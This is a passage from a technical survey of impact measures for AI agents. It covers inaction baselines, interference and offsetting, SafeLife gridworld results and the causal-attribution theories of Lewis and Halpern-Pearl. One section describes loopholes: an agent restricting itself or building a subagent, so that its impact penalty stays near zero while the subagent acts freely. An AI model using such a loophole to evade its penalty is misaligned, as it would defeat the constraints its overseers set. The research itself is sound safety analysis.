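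The plain baseline always compares against a house that the agent never left, with the door shut and the vase intact. Leaving the door open brings a penalty of 1 at every step after the vase breaks, and closing it brings none. The baseline needs no rollouts here because the vase breaks during the trip. If the wind broke the vase only after the agent had reached the store and the episode had ended, the plain baseline too would need a rollout from the final state.

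### The red light and the winding road

Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika) gives a version of the problem with a car. The car must accelerate to drive along a straight road from A to B, and it then keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. It is heading towards a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road, so if the agent does nothing, the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian.

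With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later hits anyone. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so running the light adds no penalty, and braking would probably add one because it departs from the default. The plain baseline compares the moving car with one that never left A. The pedestrian crosses safely if the car stays at A, so the agent has a reason to brake.

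In the discussion under the post, someone objected that a car that kills a pedestrian and a car that makes a pigeon fly off the road both cause delayed effects, but only one of those effects matters. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should penalize the pedestrian's death more, as a measure based on lost options does. Others doubted that counting options could reproduce how people weigh the lives of humans, cats and pigeons, and Krakovna agreed that some knowledge of what things mean to people is probably unavoidable.

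On the winding road, the stepwise baseline already lets the agent spill coffee without penalty, because doing nothing would crash the car and spill it anyway. Rollouts add an undeserved penalty. At each bend, they compare "steer, then do nothing" with "do nothing". Steering keeps the car on the road a little longer, so a measure that counts every difference penalizes the agent at every bend for not having crashed yet. The plain baseline avoids this because it compares against a car that never set off.

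*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a default that also applies outside driving, which Kosoy proposed for agents that can hand a decision to a human at any step. It compares the agent's performance with how well the agent would be expected to do if it always handed over. On the winding road, this would mean a comparison with a human driving, which is far more sensible than a comparison with a car nobody is steering. It requires a human who is available and able to drive, and a prediction of what that human would do.

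### When an agent should undo its own work

Closing the door is offsetting, just like putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. We want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because taking the vase off the belt was the goal of that task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the store.

No baseline contains the information needed to tell good offsetting from bad. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds, and the plain baseline creates an incentive for both. Krakovna's post describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding bad offsetting. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but brings back interference.

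She prefers the repair already described for the vase, which is to use the plain baseline and prevent the bad offsetting by rewarding the agent for every step on which the task stays done. This seems reasonable because designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they do have to specify what they want done. The reward must be large enough, however. On the two-square belt of the previous section, the penalty for a rescued vase under the plain baseline was about 0.005β per step. A reward of 1 per step for an intact vase outweighs that penalty only while β is below about 200. Above that, the agent is again better off with a broken vase.

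If designers can't rewrite the reward, they can restart the plain baseline each time the agent earns one. On the belt, the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. The baseline then assumes the agent does nothing from that point, when the vase is already safe, so putting the vase back counts as new damage. In the door example, the agent earns no reward before it reaches the store, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion of the task. If a designer gave small rewards for progress, the baseline would restart just after the door opened. The restarts also need rollouts, or the agent would avoid the penalty for effects that haven't yet occurred when the baseline restarts.

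In practice, the plain baseline also conflicts with standard learning methods, which assume that the reward depends on the current state and action, or at most on the last transition. The baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the start. Krakovna suggested drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or applying a single penalty at the beginning by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction. The second option needs a complete model of the environment, while ordinary inaction rollouts need only a model of the effects of no-ops.

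By the end of 2020, the door example had led Krakovna and her colleagues to recommend the plain baseline instead of the stepwise one.

### Rewarding an agent for tasks it might get later

The same paper offered a new way to derive the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues started from the reason side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. So in addition to its task reward, the agent receives an auxiliary reward for being able to do possible future tasks:

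r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach that task's goal from s. D(s) is 1 in a final state and 1 − γ elsewhere. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the goal. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reduce to a reward for reversibility, the counterpart of the unreachability penalty.

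In a changing world this reward leads to interference, as on the sushi belt: every future task that involves the food is about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To state this precisely, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero, so that the agent has no reason to do anything except collect the auxiliary reward. Let W_π(s₀) be the discounted sum of auxiliary reward that a policy π can expect from the start, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if some policy π has

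W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the default. If it does gain, the auxiliary reward itself is the cause.

Two states are enough to produce such an incentive. Let x₀ be food on the plate and x₁ be food eaten. Action a leads from x₀ to x₁, action b stays in x₀, and nothing leads back from x₁. The baseline policy always takes a. From x₀ the agent can do task 0 (be in x₀) at once and task 1 (be in x₁) after one step, so its options there are worth F(0) + γF(1). From x₁ it can do only task 1, so they are worth F(1). Both policies begin in x₀ and collect the same reward there. From the next step on, the baseline policy collects γβF(1) in total, and a policy that always stays collects γβ(F(0) + γF(1)). Staying is better when

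F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99, this holds unless the agent expects task 1 to be at least a hundred times as likely as task 0. If both are equally likely, the options in x₀ are worth almost twice as much as those in x₁. So the agent has a reason to interfere under nearly any guess about future tasks.

The remedy is a reference agent that follows the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. The two agents then set off for the same future goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived:

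Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

The agent now gets no reward for keeping an option that the reference agent has lost. After one step the reference agent is in x₁, where task 0 is impossible, so an agent that stays in x₀ gets nothing from task 0. It gets only γF(1) from task 1, compared with F(1) if it had followed the baseline, so it no longer gains by saving the food.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that this holds in every deterministic environment. The larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) is never greater than γ^Nᵢ(s′), which is what the agent would earn by following the baseline. Summing over tasks and time steps gives W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀) for every policy π. In this setting the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the plain baseline. The theorem rules out interference but not bad offsetting, which they again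 leave to the task reward, and it takes the baseline policy as given.

### Why chance breaks the guarantee

The proof fails when the environment is random. In the paper's example, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time.

We count only future tasks that need an intact vase, and we ignore discounting. The vase in the reference agent's world survives with probability 0.9, and so does the agent's own vase if the agent does nothing. If chance events in the two worlds are independent, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the doorway, its own vase is certain to survive, so both survive with probability 0.9. The agent therefore gains 0.09 by interfering.

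If the same random seed governs both worlds, the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. Doing nothing and blocking the doorway then both give 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it. The comparison is again with what would have happened in this particular history. With separate draws, the agent guards against accidents that happen only in its own world.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggested defining interference with the seed held fixed, but they didn't see how to do this outside a simulator, since nobody can rerun a kitchen with the same gusts of wind. It works well inside a simulator. In *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, Chen, Wang and Li (2026) added a random background process to four simulated control tasks and mixed it into everything the agent observed. They copied the starting state, tried each candidate first action from it, and used the same noise and later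 actions in every copy for 12 steps. This made the background identical in every copy, so subtracting one copy from another removed it. Models trained on the differences ranked actions better than models trained to predict the whole future. But this training also requires an environment that can be run repeatedly from the same state with the same noise.

### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward on the sushi belt and in four worlds where the agent could cause side effects. One was the box world from the 2019 comparison, and one had a vase on the shortest path. The other two were Sokoban-style puzzles in which an agent collecting two or three coins could jam the same number of boxes against walls. The learned version of the reward used a small neural network to estimate how hard each goal was to reach from each state. The figures are averages per episode.

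| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interferences | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects | Three coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
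| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

As the theorem predicts, the baseline policy cut interference, from 1 to 0 in the exact version and from 0.64 to 0.05 in the learned one. The learned version was much less reliable at avoiding side effects. In the largest puzzle, where only the learned version could run, it still jammed about one box in three. Reversibility's clean result on the sushi belt is the same artefact as unreachability's in 2019.

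The results support the claim that a baseline policy prevents interference. But none of these worlds contains an open door or a red light, so the case for preferring the plain baseline to the stepwise one rests on the worked example.

### Agents that tie their own hands

Stuart Armstrong, who had written about low-impact agents with Benjamin Levinstein in 2017, objected that these penalties make an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later.

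In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on changes in how easily it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press, so each step that changes its distance from the red button adds to the penalty. The short route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red one. The long route takes 46 steps and stays at least 7 squares away. If the robot disables its own ability to move south for a while, it is penalized once. After that it can't reach the red button soon from anywhere, so its distance from the button stops mattering, and it takes the short route without further penalty.

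The robot never intended to go south to the red button. It restricts itself only because this changes the counterfactual that sets its penalty. The trick is possible under the plain and starting-state baselines as well as the stepwise one, because under all three the penalty depends on what the robot could do from where it stands.

One reply was that the inconsistency comes from leaving the self-restriction out of the model. If "cannot move south" is part of the state, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the agent is formally consistent. Armstrong had reached much the same result but did not find it reassuring, because the consistent agent still moves into a state in which it can't go south. Another reply was that some self-restriction may be welcome, for instance if an agent gains power only in a narrow, specialized form.

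A second objection applies specifically to the stepwise baseline. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong imagines an agent that builds a subagent, a second agent with the same goal. From then on, the first agent takes only the no-op. Since its last action is always the no-op, the actual state in a deterministic world always equals the baseline state, and the penalty is zero. The subagent can do anything without adding to the penalty, provided it leaves the first agent free to do nothing.

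The plain baseline works better here, because it compares against a world where the agent never built anything. If the penalty measures facts about the world, it counts all of the subagent's effects. If it measures what the agent itself can do, as attainable utility does, it protects only partly. A rule that the agent must keep an ability still works, but the agent can get around a rule that it must never gain one by having the subagent hold the new power.

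Commenters answered that rollouts repair the stepwise baseline here as well. "Build the subagent, then do nothing" leads to a very different world from "do nothing", so the agent is penalized when it builds. The designer can also choose auxiliary rewards that any active subagent is bound to affect. The reply was that some penalty isn't enough. The designer has to set it low enough for the agent to do useful work, and a capable subagent, with its fine control over the auxiliary rewards, might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task. Building one also moves the agent from the stepwise baseline to something close to the plain one for the rest of the episode. On a winding road this lowers the total penalty, because the agent is penalized once for building and then avoids the penalty at every bend. The commenter who defended rollouts accepted this last point and called it a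 general fault that still needed fixing.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) addresses the same loophole by contract. It treats each consequential action of a software agent as something to insure. The agent pays a toll equal to the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default fixed in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. Within one insured unit, the total toll depends only on the agent's exposure at the start and at the end, so the agent can't save money by splitting an action into small pieces.

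The toll is stepwise and shares the weakness of the door example. An action that reduces risk never lowers the agent's total toll, so an agent that has incurred the toll for opening the door gains nothing by closing it. Chen's theorem requires that the record of exposure not reset when an agent works through a proxy, such as a subagent, and the paper warns that simple contracts fail to meet this condition.

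## A grid world that is chaotic without the agent

An agent that leaves the dish alone on the conveyor belts can match the imagined history exactly, but this isn't possible in a chaotic world, where a tiny change leads to a completely different state later. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a grid world with this property to test whether agents can avoid side effects in surroundings that keep changing.

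SafeLife runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells are alive or dead. At each time step, every cell updates based on its eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all others stay as they are. Some patterns never change under these rules, some repeat, some travel across the grid, and some grow chaotically.

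The agent walks through this grid and can create or remove cells next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect its reward, and the test is whether it leaves them intact anyway. Some levels contain spawners, which create live yellow cells at random.

Another rule prevents cells next to the agent from coming to life or dying. Wainwright and Eckersley added it because a single cell placed by the agent would otherwise die at once, but it also lets the agent disturb a pattern just by walking past.

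### One step beside a blinker

A blinker is a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. Suppose the agent walks up from the right, spends one step beside the right-hand end of a horizontal blinker, and walks away. Both end cells would normally die as the blinker flips, but the one beside the agent can't. That leaves a T of four cells, which grows over the next nine steps into four separate blinkers, with twelve live cells in total.

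If the agent arrives one step later, the blinker is vertical. The cell to the right of its middle should now come to life but can't, so only two live cells remain, and both die at the next step. Arriving one step later therefore leaves no live cells instead of twelve.

The agent changed the blinker in both cases, and a good measure should count that. The problem is with cells that the background would have kept scrambling anyway.

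### Why one imagined history is not enough

Suppose a region of 100 cells surrounds a spawner, each cell is alive 30% of the time, and the deviation measure counts the cells that differ from the inaction baseline. The agent walks past and freezes a few cells for one step. Some time later, the region resembles its baseline version only in the overall share of live cells. If we treat the two as independent draws, each cell differs with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the agent is penalized for about 42 changed cells. Using the same random seed in both histories doesn't help, because the new cells land among different neighbours.

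If the agent also destroys a green block of four cells that would never have changed, the count rises to about 46. Chance alone moves the count by about 5 either way, so the damage is hard to see. Lowering the penalty weight λ doesn't solve this, because the walk is worthwhile only if the task's reward is more than 42λ, and the penalty for the block is then less than a tenth of that reward.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in chaotic environments generally, where the agent either does nothing or faces no real restraint. The stepwise baseline has this problem too, since an action and a no-op also lead to diverging futures. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, which foresees more of the differences and so expects a larger penalty.

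### Averaging before comparing

Wainwright and Eckersley's side-effect score avoids this by comparing averages. When an episode ends after t steps, they run the grid for another 1,000 steps without the agent. They also run a copy of the starting grid for t steps without the agent's actions and then for another 1,000. For each run they record how often each cell was alive in each colour, which gives two maps of densities between 0 and 1.

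The score is the earth mover's distance between the maps, the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a unit of density a distance x counts as tanh(x/5) work, which approaches 1 for long distances, and adding or removing a unit counts as 1.

In the example, every cell near the spawner has a density of about 0.3 in both maps, so most of the 42 differences disappear. The lost green block still adds 4. If the blinker is green, its death adds 3, and its growth into four blinkers adds about 10. A blinker that is one step out of phase adds nothing, although it differs from its counterpart at every step. The remaining sampling error is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells.

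The method uses an average over time in one run in place of an average over many possible runs. This is reasonable on a small board where patterns soon settle or keep regrowing, but less so if a chance event has a permanent effect. For example, if a stray yellow pattern had an even chance of destroying a green block early on, the run without the agent shows only one of the two outcomes, however long it continues.

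The score also needs a full simulation, and agents trained on it would learn to optimize the test score, so Wainwright and Eckersley used it only for testing. For training, they used a simple starting-state penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its initial value. In still levels where the agent had to remove red cells, a penalty of λ = 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, but also lowered task performance from 0.76 to 0.70.

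With spawners present, the penalty led to interference. The agent destroyed yellow cells because the starting grid had not contained them. At λ = 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09, about the level of sampling error, to 0.91, and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. At λ = 1.5, the agent completed about 1% of its task.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the attainable-utility penalty to SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in their earlier gridworlds, so they could not create an auxiliary reward by assigning a random reward to each state. Instead, they had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the resulting images to a single number. They used this number as the only auxiliary reward, although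 it has no evident connection with the task or with green cells.

A second network then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. After that, the agent trained on its task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared this with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, both without a penalty and with a starting-state penalty. They used four tasks, three of which were static.

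| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to plain PPO | Reward with attainable utility | Starting-state penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy, still | 27.8% | Higher than plain PPO | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Remove cells, easy, still | About 75% | Similar to plain PPO | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns, still | 63% | Lower than plain PPO | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
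| Create cells, with spawners | 39% | 111% of plain PPO | Usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility did on two of the three still tasks, where there were no background changes to count against the agent. Once spawners were added, the agent with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically, while the agent with attainable utility earned more reward than plain PPO and caused less than half the side effects.

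The study also tested DQN, another standard algorithm without a penalty, which did very badly with spawners. A cruder attainable-utility penalty, which took its auxiliary reward from a random projection of the image, barely reduced side effects on two of the still tasks but cut them by 48% in the level with spawners.

Attainable utility probably handles spawners well because it compares expected values instead of grids. If walking past a yellow region only reshuffles it, the agent can expect about as much auxiliary reward afterwards as if it had stood still, so the penalty stays small. Turner and colleagues emphasized that the penalty is light for changes the agent can easily reverse. They could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked so well, or why four or eight worked worse.

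The main comparison tested agents on the eight levels they had trained on. In separate runs on the easy creation task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels but stayed below those of plain PPO. Agents stopped moving when the penalty weight was too high.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a safe agent only to avoid side effects and a second agent to do the task, with a penalty for actions the safe agent would be unlikely to choose. They tested on 100 levels not seen in training. When the task was to remove cells in a changing level, an agent with an ordinary impact penalty caused little damage but failed the task, while all the SARL agents learned it. When the task was to create cells, the agent with the ordinary penalty did about as well as a SARL agent guided by a safe agent from another task, and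 SARL agents trained from scratch were somewhat faster.

A safe agent trained only in still levels was able to guide a task agent in changing ones. Still levels have no background dynamics, so the safe agent could not have learned to suppress them during training. The evidence is limited, though, because Miret and colleagues chose the runs they judged to have the best balance of performance and safety.

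Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), included the SafeLife work. Lindner and colleagues still treated chaotic environments as an open problem in 2021, and in 2023 Naiff and Goel argued that an impact measure should count only predictable effects. In their example, someone lifts a finger, the weather changes, a couple conceive a few seconds later than they would have, and a different person is born. Nobody would want an agent to avoid lifting a finger for that reason.

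### An AI that was never switched on

An older proposal, Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), had already built predictability into the definition of impact. It compares the world with one in which the AI was never successfully switched on. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the penalty depends on how much the probabilities of future events differ between X and not-X.

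This baseline differs from a series of no-ops. A SafeLife agent freezes cells even when it stands still beside a blinker, whereas an absent agent freezes none. In the real world, people may also react to knowing that an AI is running, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing it in a box where nobody can tell whether it is active.

Every atom will sooner or later be in a different place depending on X. They therefore describe the world by a vast list of coarser facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values for these facts, their first penalty is

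R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

They illustrate the idea with a very close election. The AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits. Partly for that reason, the voter chooses Alice, and she wins by that one vote. If her chance of winning was 50% whether or not anyone switched the AI on, the difference in probability is zero and the breakfast counts as harmless. If the AI had planned to tamper with the count, raising her chance to 99%, the difference would be 0.49.

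The penalty must average the facts in each world first and then compare the averages. Naiff and Goel restate the proposal using the expected difference between the facts in the two worlds. If the two elections are independent coin flips, their results differ half the time, so that version gives an expected difference of 0.5 and penalizes the AI for chaos even if it changes nobody's chances.

The formula with the maximum can also make a large change look small. Ten independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, give 1,024 possible descriptions of the world. An AI that fixes one of the facts changes the probability of each description by only 1/1,024, so the formula gives 1/1,024. Adding up the sizes of the differences and halving the total gives 0.5, which is much more sensible. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their measure, though.

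Whether serving a particular breakfast counts as a large impact also depends on what the AI can predict. If the AI could foresee that serving apricots would get Alice elected, serving them would no longer be a random disturbance. Counting that as a large impact seems right, since the AI would in effect be choosing the winner. But if the AI could predict very well, few breakfasts would count as low impact.

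The proposal gives up identifying what caused the actual outcome. Alice won because of the apricots, and the but-for test confirms it. Comparing probabilities gives an impact of zero, which is a good reason not to penalize the AI for making breakfast, but it doesn't explain why Alice won.

### The Russian heatwave of 2010

Climate scientists face the same choice when asked whether global warming caused a particular spell of weather. In July 2010 a stalled high-pressure system brought western Russia temperatures more than 5°C above the long-term average, and about 55,000 people died.

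Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* that the heatwave was mainly natural. They ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the ocean temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide levels of July 2010. The average response was weak, though individual runs produced similar heat through chance variations in the weather. They also found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures from 1880 to 2009.

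Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, simulated Moscow's July temperatures as a slow trend plus random variation. They found that local warming had increased the expected number of heat records in the last decade fivefold. One in five such records would have been expected without the warming, so they calculated an 80% probability that the 2010 record would not have occurred without it.

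Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, showed how both conclusions could hold. They ran a climate model about 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. A July as hot as that of 2010 came once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. The same shift made a once-in-33-years heatwave about 1°C hotter. Warming therefore accounted for about 1°C of an anomaly of more than 5°C, but for two-thirds of the probability of a July that hot (1 − 33/99).

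A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.24°C reproduces these figures. On this curve, a July at least 5.2°C above the old average occurs once in 99 years. If the average rises by 1°C, the same temperature is 4.2°C above the new average, and a July at least that hot occurs once in 33 years. Extreme values lie where the curve falls steeply, so a small shift in the average multiplies their frequency.

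Otto and colleagues called their numbers illustrative, because the model ran about 3°C too hot and the result depends on how they corrected it. They also did not settle whether July had warmed. If it had not, as Dole and colleagues found, there would be no shift to raise the probability. In a blog post, *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou traced the missing trend partly to a correction for city heat. The correction lowered the warming in every month by the same 1.8°C, although Moscow's extra heat is mostly a winter effect. Satellites showed the region's Julys warming by 1.4°C between 1979 and 2009. Otto and colleagues also found a warming trend after 1950, which makes the case for a raised probability stronger than the case against it.

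The shares of a risk due to different causes can add up to more than 100%. A later analysis, summarized by ClimateChangePost, found that dry soil alone had raised the risk of a severe heatwave in 2010 sixfold, that climate change alone had roughly tripled it, and that the two together had raised it 13-fold. By the same arithmetic as before, dry soil accounts for 83% of the risk and climate change for 67%.

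Otto and colleagues also suggested a clearer wording of the 80% figure: warming had made such a record five times as likely. The original wording, about whether this record would have occurred, has the same problem as SafeLife. Suppose a farmer had left his tractor in the shed one day in 1960. By 2010 the weather would have been a fresh draw from the same climate, with a 1 in 33 chance of such a July. The heatwave would therefore have had about a 97% chance of not happening that year, which is the tractor's chance of passing the but-for test. Without the warming, the weather would have been a fresh draw from the older climate, and the figure is 99%. The but-for test barely distinguishes a tractor from half a century of warming, even though the warming tripled the probability of such a July and the tractor left it unchanged.

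## A bottle that would have broken anyway

The but-for test can count a tractor as a cause of a heatwave, and it can also miss someone who plainly did the damage. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Billy's isn't either, since the bottle would have broken without his throw too.

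If we replace Billy with a rotten branch that is about to fall on the bottle, Suzy has the same defence, that the bottle was about to break anyway, but the backup is now part of the background dynamics. Under an inaction baseline, this defence works from the moment the branch would have landed. It works less well in court. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house, where fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They expect many juries to call fire A the actual cause, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed the house.

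This is preemption, which differs from overdetermination, where both stones hit at the same instant. *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000) sets the simultaneous case aside as a poor test of theories, because people are unsure whether to call each stone a cause or only the pair. When Suzy's stone gets there first, people are sure that hers is the cause, so a theory of causation ought to match their judgment.

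### Lewis's two answers

The philosopher David Lewis first tried to keep the but-for test by applying it in steps. In *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), he defined event B as causally dependent on event A if B would not have occurred without A. In his account, A causes B if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B, even if B would have happened without A.

This works if the backup drops out early. Suppose Billy lowers his arm when he sees Suzy throw. Once her stone is halfway to the bottle, the breakage depends on the stone, because Billy is no longer going to throw. The stone's being halfway there depends on her throw, which completes the chain. In a reply reprinted with his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis argues that if the stone had not been halfway there, Suzy would still have thrown, her throw would somehow have gone wrong, and Billy would still have lowered his arm. He rejects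 reasoning backward from the stone's absence to the conclusion that Suzy never threw it, in which case Billy would have thrown his.

In the original story, though, Billy has already thrown. Even if Suzy's stone vanished a centimetre from the glass, his would still break the bottle, so the chain is missing its last link. The same difficulty arises if a falling branch takes the place of Billy's stone.

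Causal chains can also lead us to give false credit. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, Billy has an illness that is not fatal. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. One dose is harmless, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, which kept Billy alive. But if nobody had treated him on Monday, he would have had his single dose on Tuesday and lived. It is therefore odd to say, as Lewis's chain implies, that Monday's treatment saved his life.

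By 2000 Lewis had changed his mind about how to handle the bottle. Without Suzy's throw, it would have broken slightly later, and the glass would have flown differently. We normally allow that the same event might have happened a little later, so Lewis did not insist that this would have been a different breakage. He instead compared the exact times and manners in which an event might occur, which he called alterations, and left open whether they were versions of one event. One event influences another if changing the first in various ways would change whether, when or how the second occurs. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) explains that Suzy's throw influences the breakage because an earlier throw, or one at a different angle, would have changed it.

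But nearly everything has some influence. A distant planet's gravity slightly bends the path of Suzy's stone, and so does the gravity of Billy's stone. Lewis answered that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. If Suzy's own influence is also small, she still counts as the cause as long as hers is much larger than Billy's. This seems adequate for bottles, but it would not help with the tractor, which probably changed the timing and details of the weather in 2010 as much as anything else did.

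Timing can also be irrelevant to the outcome we care about. Halpern and Pearl add a character, Joe, who can't have his cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle is broken. Suzy's throw caused that, but without it he would have missed his drink at the same time and in the same way. Lewis can still connect Suzy to Joe through a chain of influence, but he then has to defend again the claim that causation carries along a chain.

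### Halpern's definition, clause by clause

Halpern and Pearl defined actual causation with structural equations in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005. The simplest version is due to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It concerns a candidate cause X = x and an outcome φ, in a given model with given background conditions:

AC1. X = x and φ both happened.

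AC2. There is a set W of other variables, and another value x′ for X, such that φ would not happen if we set X to x′ and held every variable in W at its actual value.

AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two clauses.

X can be one variable or several. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause still counts as a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant variables out of X. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

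For the bottle, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are

SH = ST

BH = BT · (1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

The second equation means that Billy's stone hits the intact bottle only if he throws and Suzy's stone has not already hit it. If the branch replaces Billy, BT means "the branch falls" and BH means "the branch hits the intact bottle".

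| History | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test uses the second row, where the bottle still breaks. Halpern's definition allows the third, where we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because if he alone doesn't throw, the bottle breaks whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The bottle would also survive if neither of them threw, but AC3 rules out the pair of throws as a cause because Suzy's throw is already a cause by itself.

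The earlier versions let us suppose that Billy had not thrown. That makes Suzy a cause, but supposing that Suzy had not thrown makes Billy a cause too, so those versions needed a further clause to exclude him. Even with that clause, the 2001 version gave the wrong answer when one man loaded a second man's gun, the second never fired, and a third man shot the prisoner. It counted loading the unused gun as a cause of death. Halpern's restriction to actual values removes this problem. It also matches how we would argue the case ourselves, by pointing out that Suzy's stone hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

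In the third row, an accurate stone, or a branch falling straight down, misses a bottle in its path, which is not what would have happened without Suzy. An inaction baseline lets background events change in response to the agent's absence, whereas Halpern's definition holds some of them fixed to isolate the causal path that led to the damage. The two methods therefore answer different questions, even when they use the same equations.

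If both stones hit together, the simpler equation BS = max(ST, BT) applies. Stopping just one throw wouldn't save the bottle, so Halpern's definition makes the pair of throws the cause and each throw only part of a cause. In his example of two companies polluting a river, the cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only company A is a cause, and if it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. The arithmetic is the same if the 60 kilograms come from a natural seep instead of company B.

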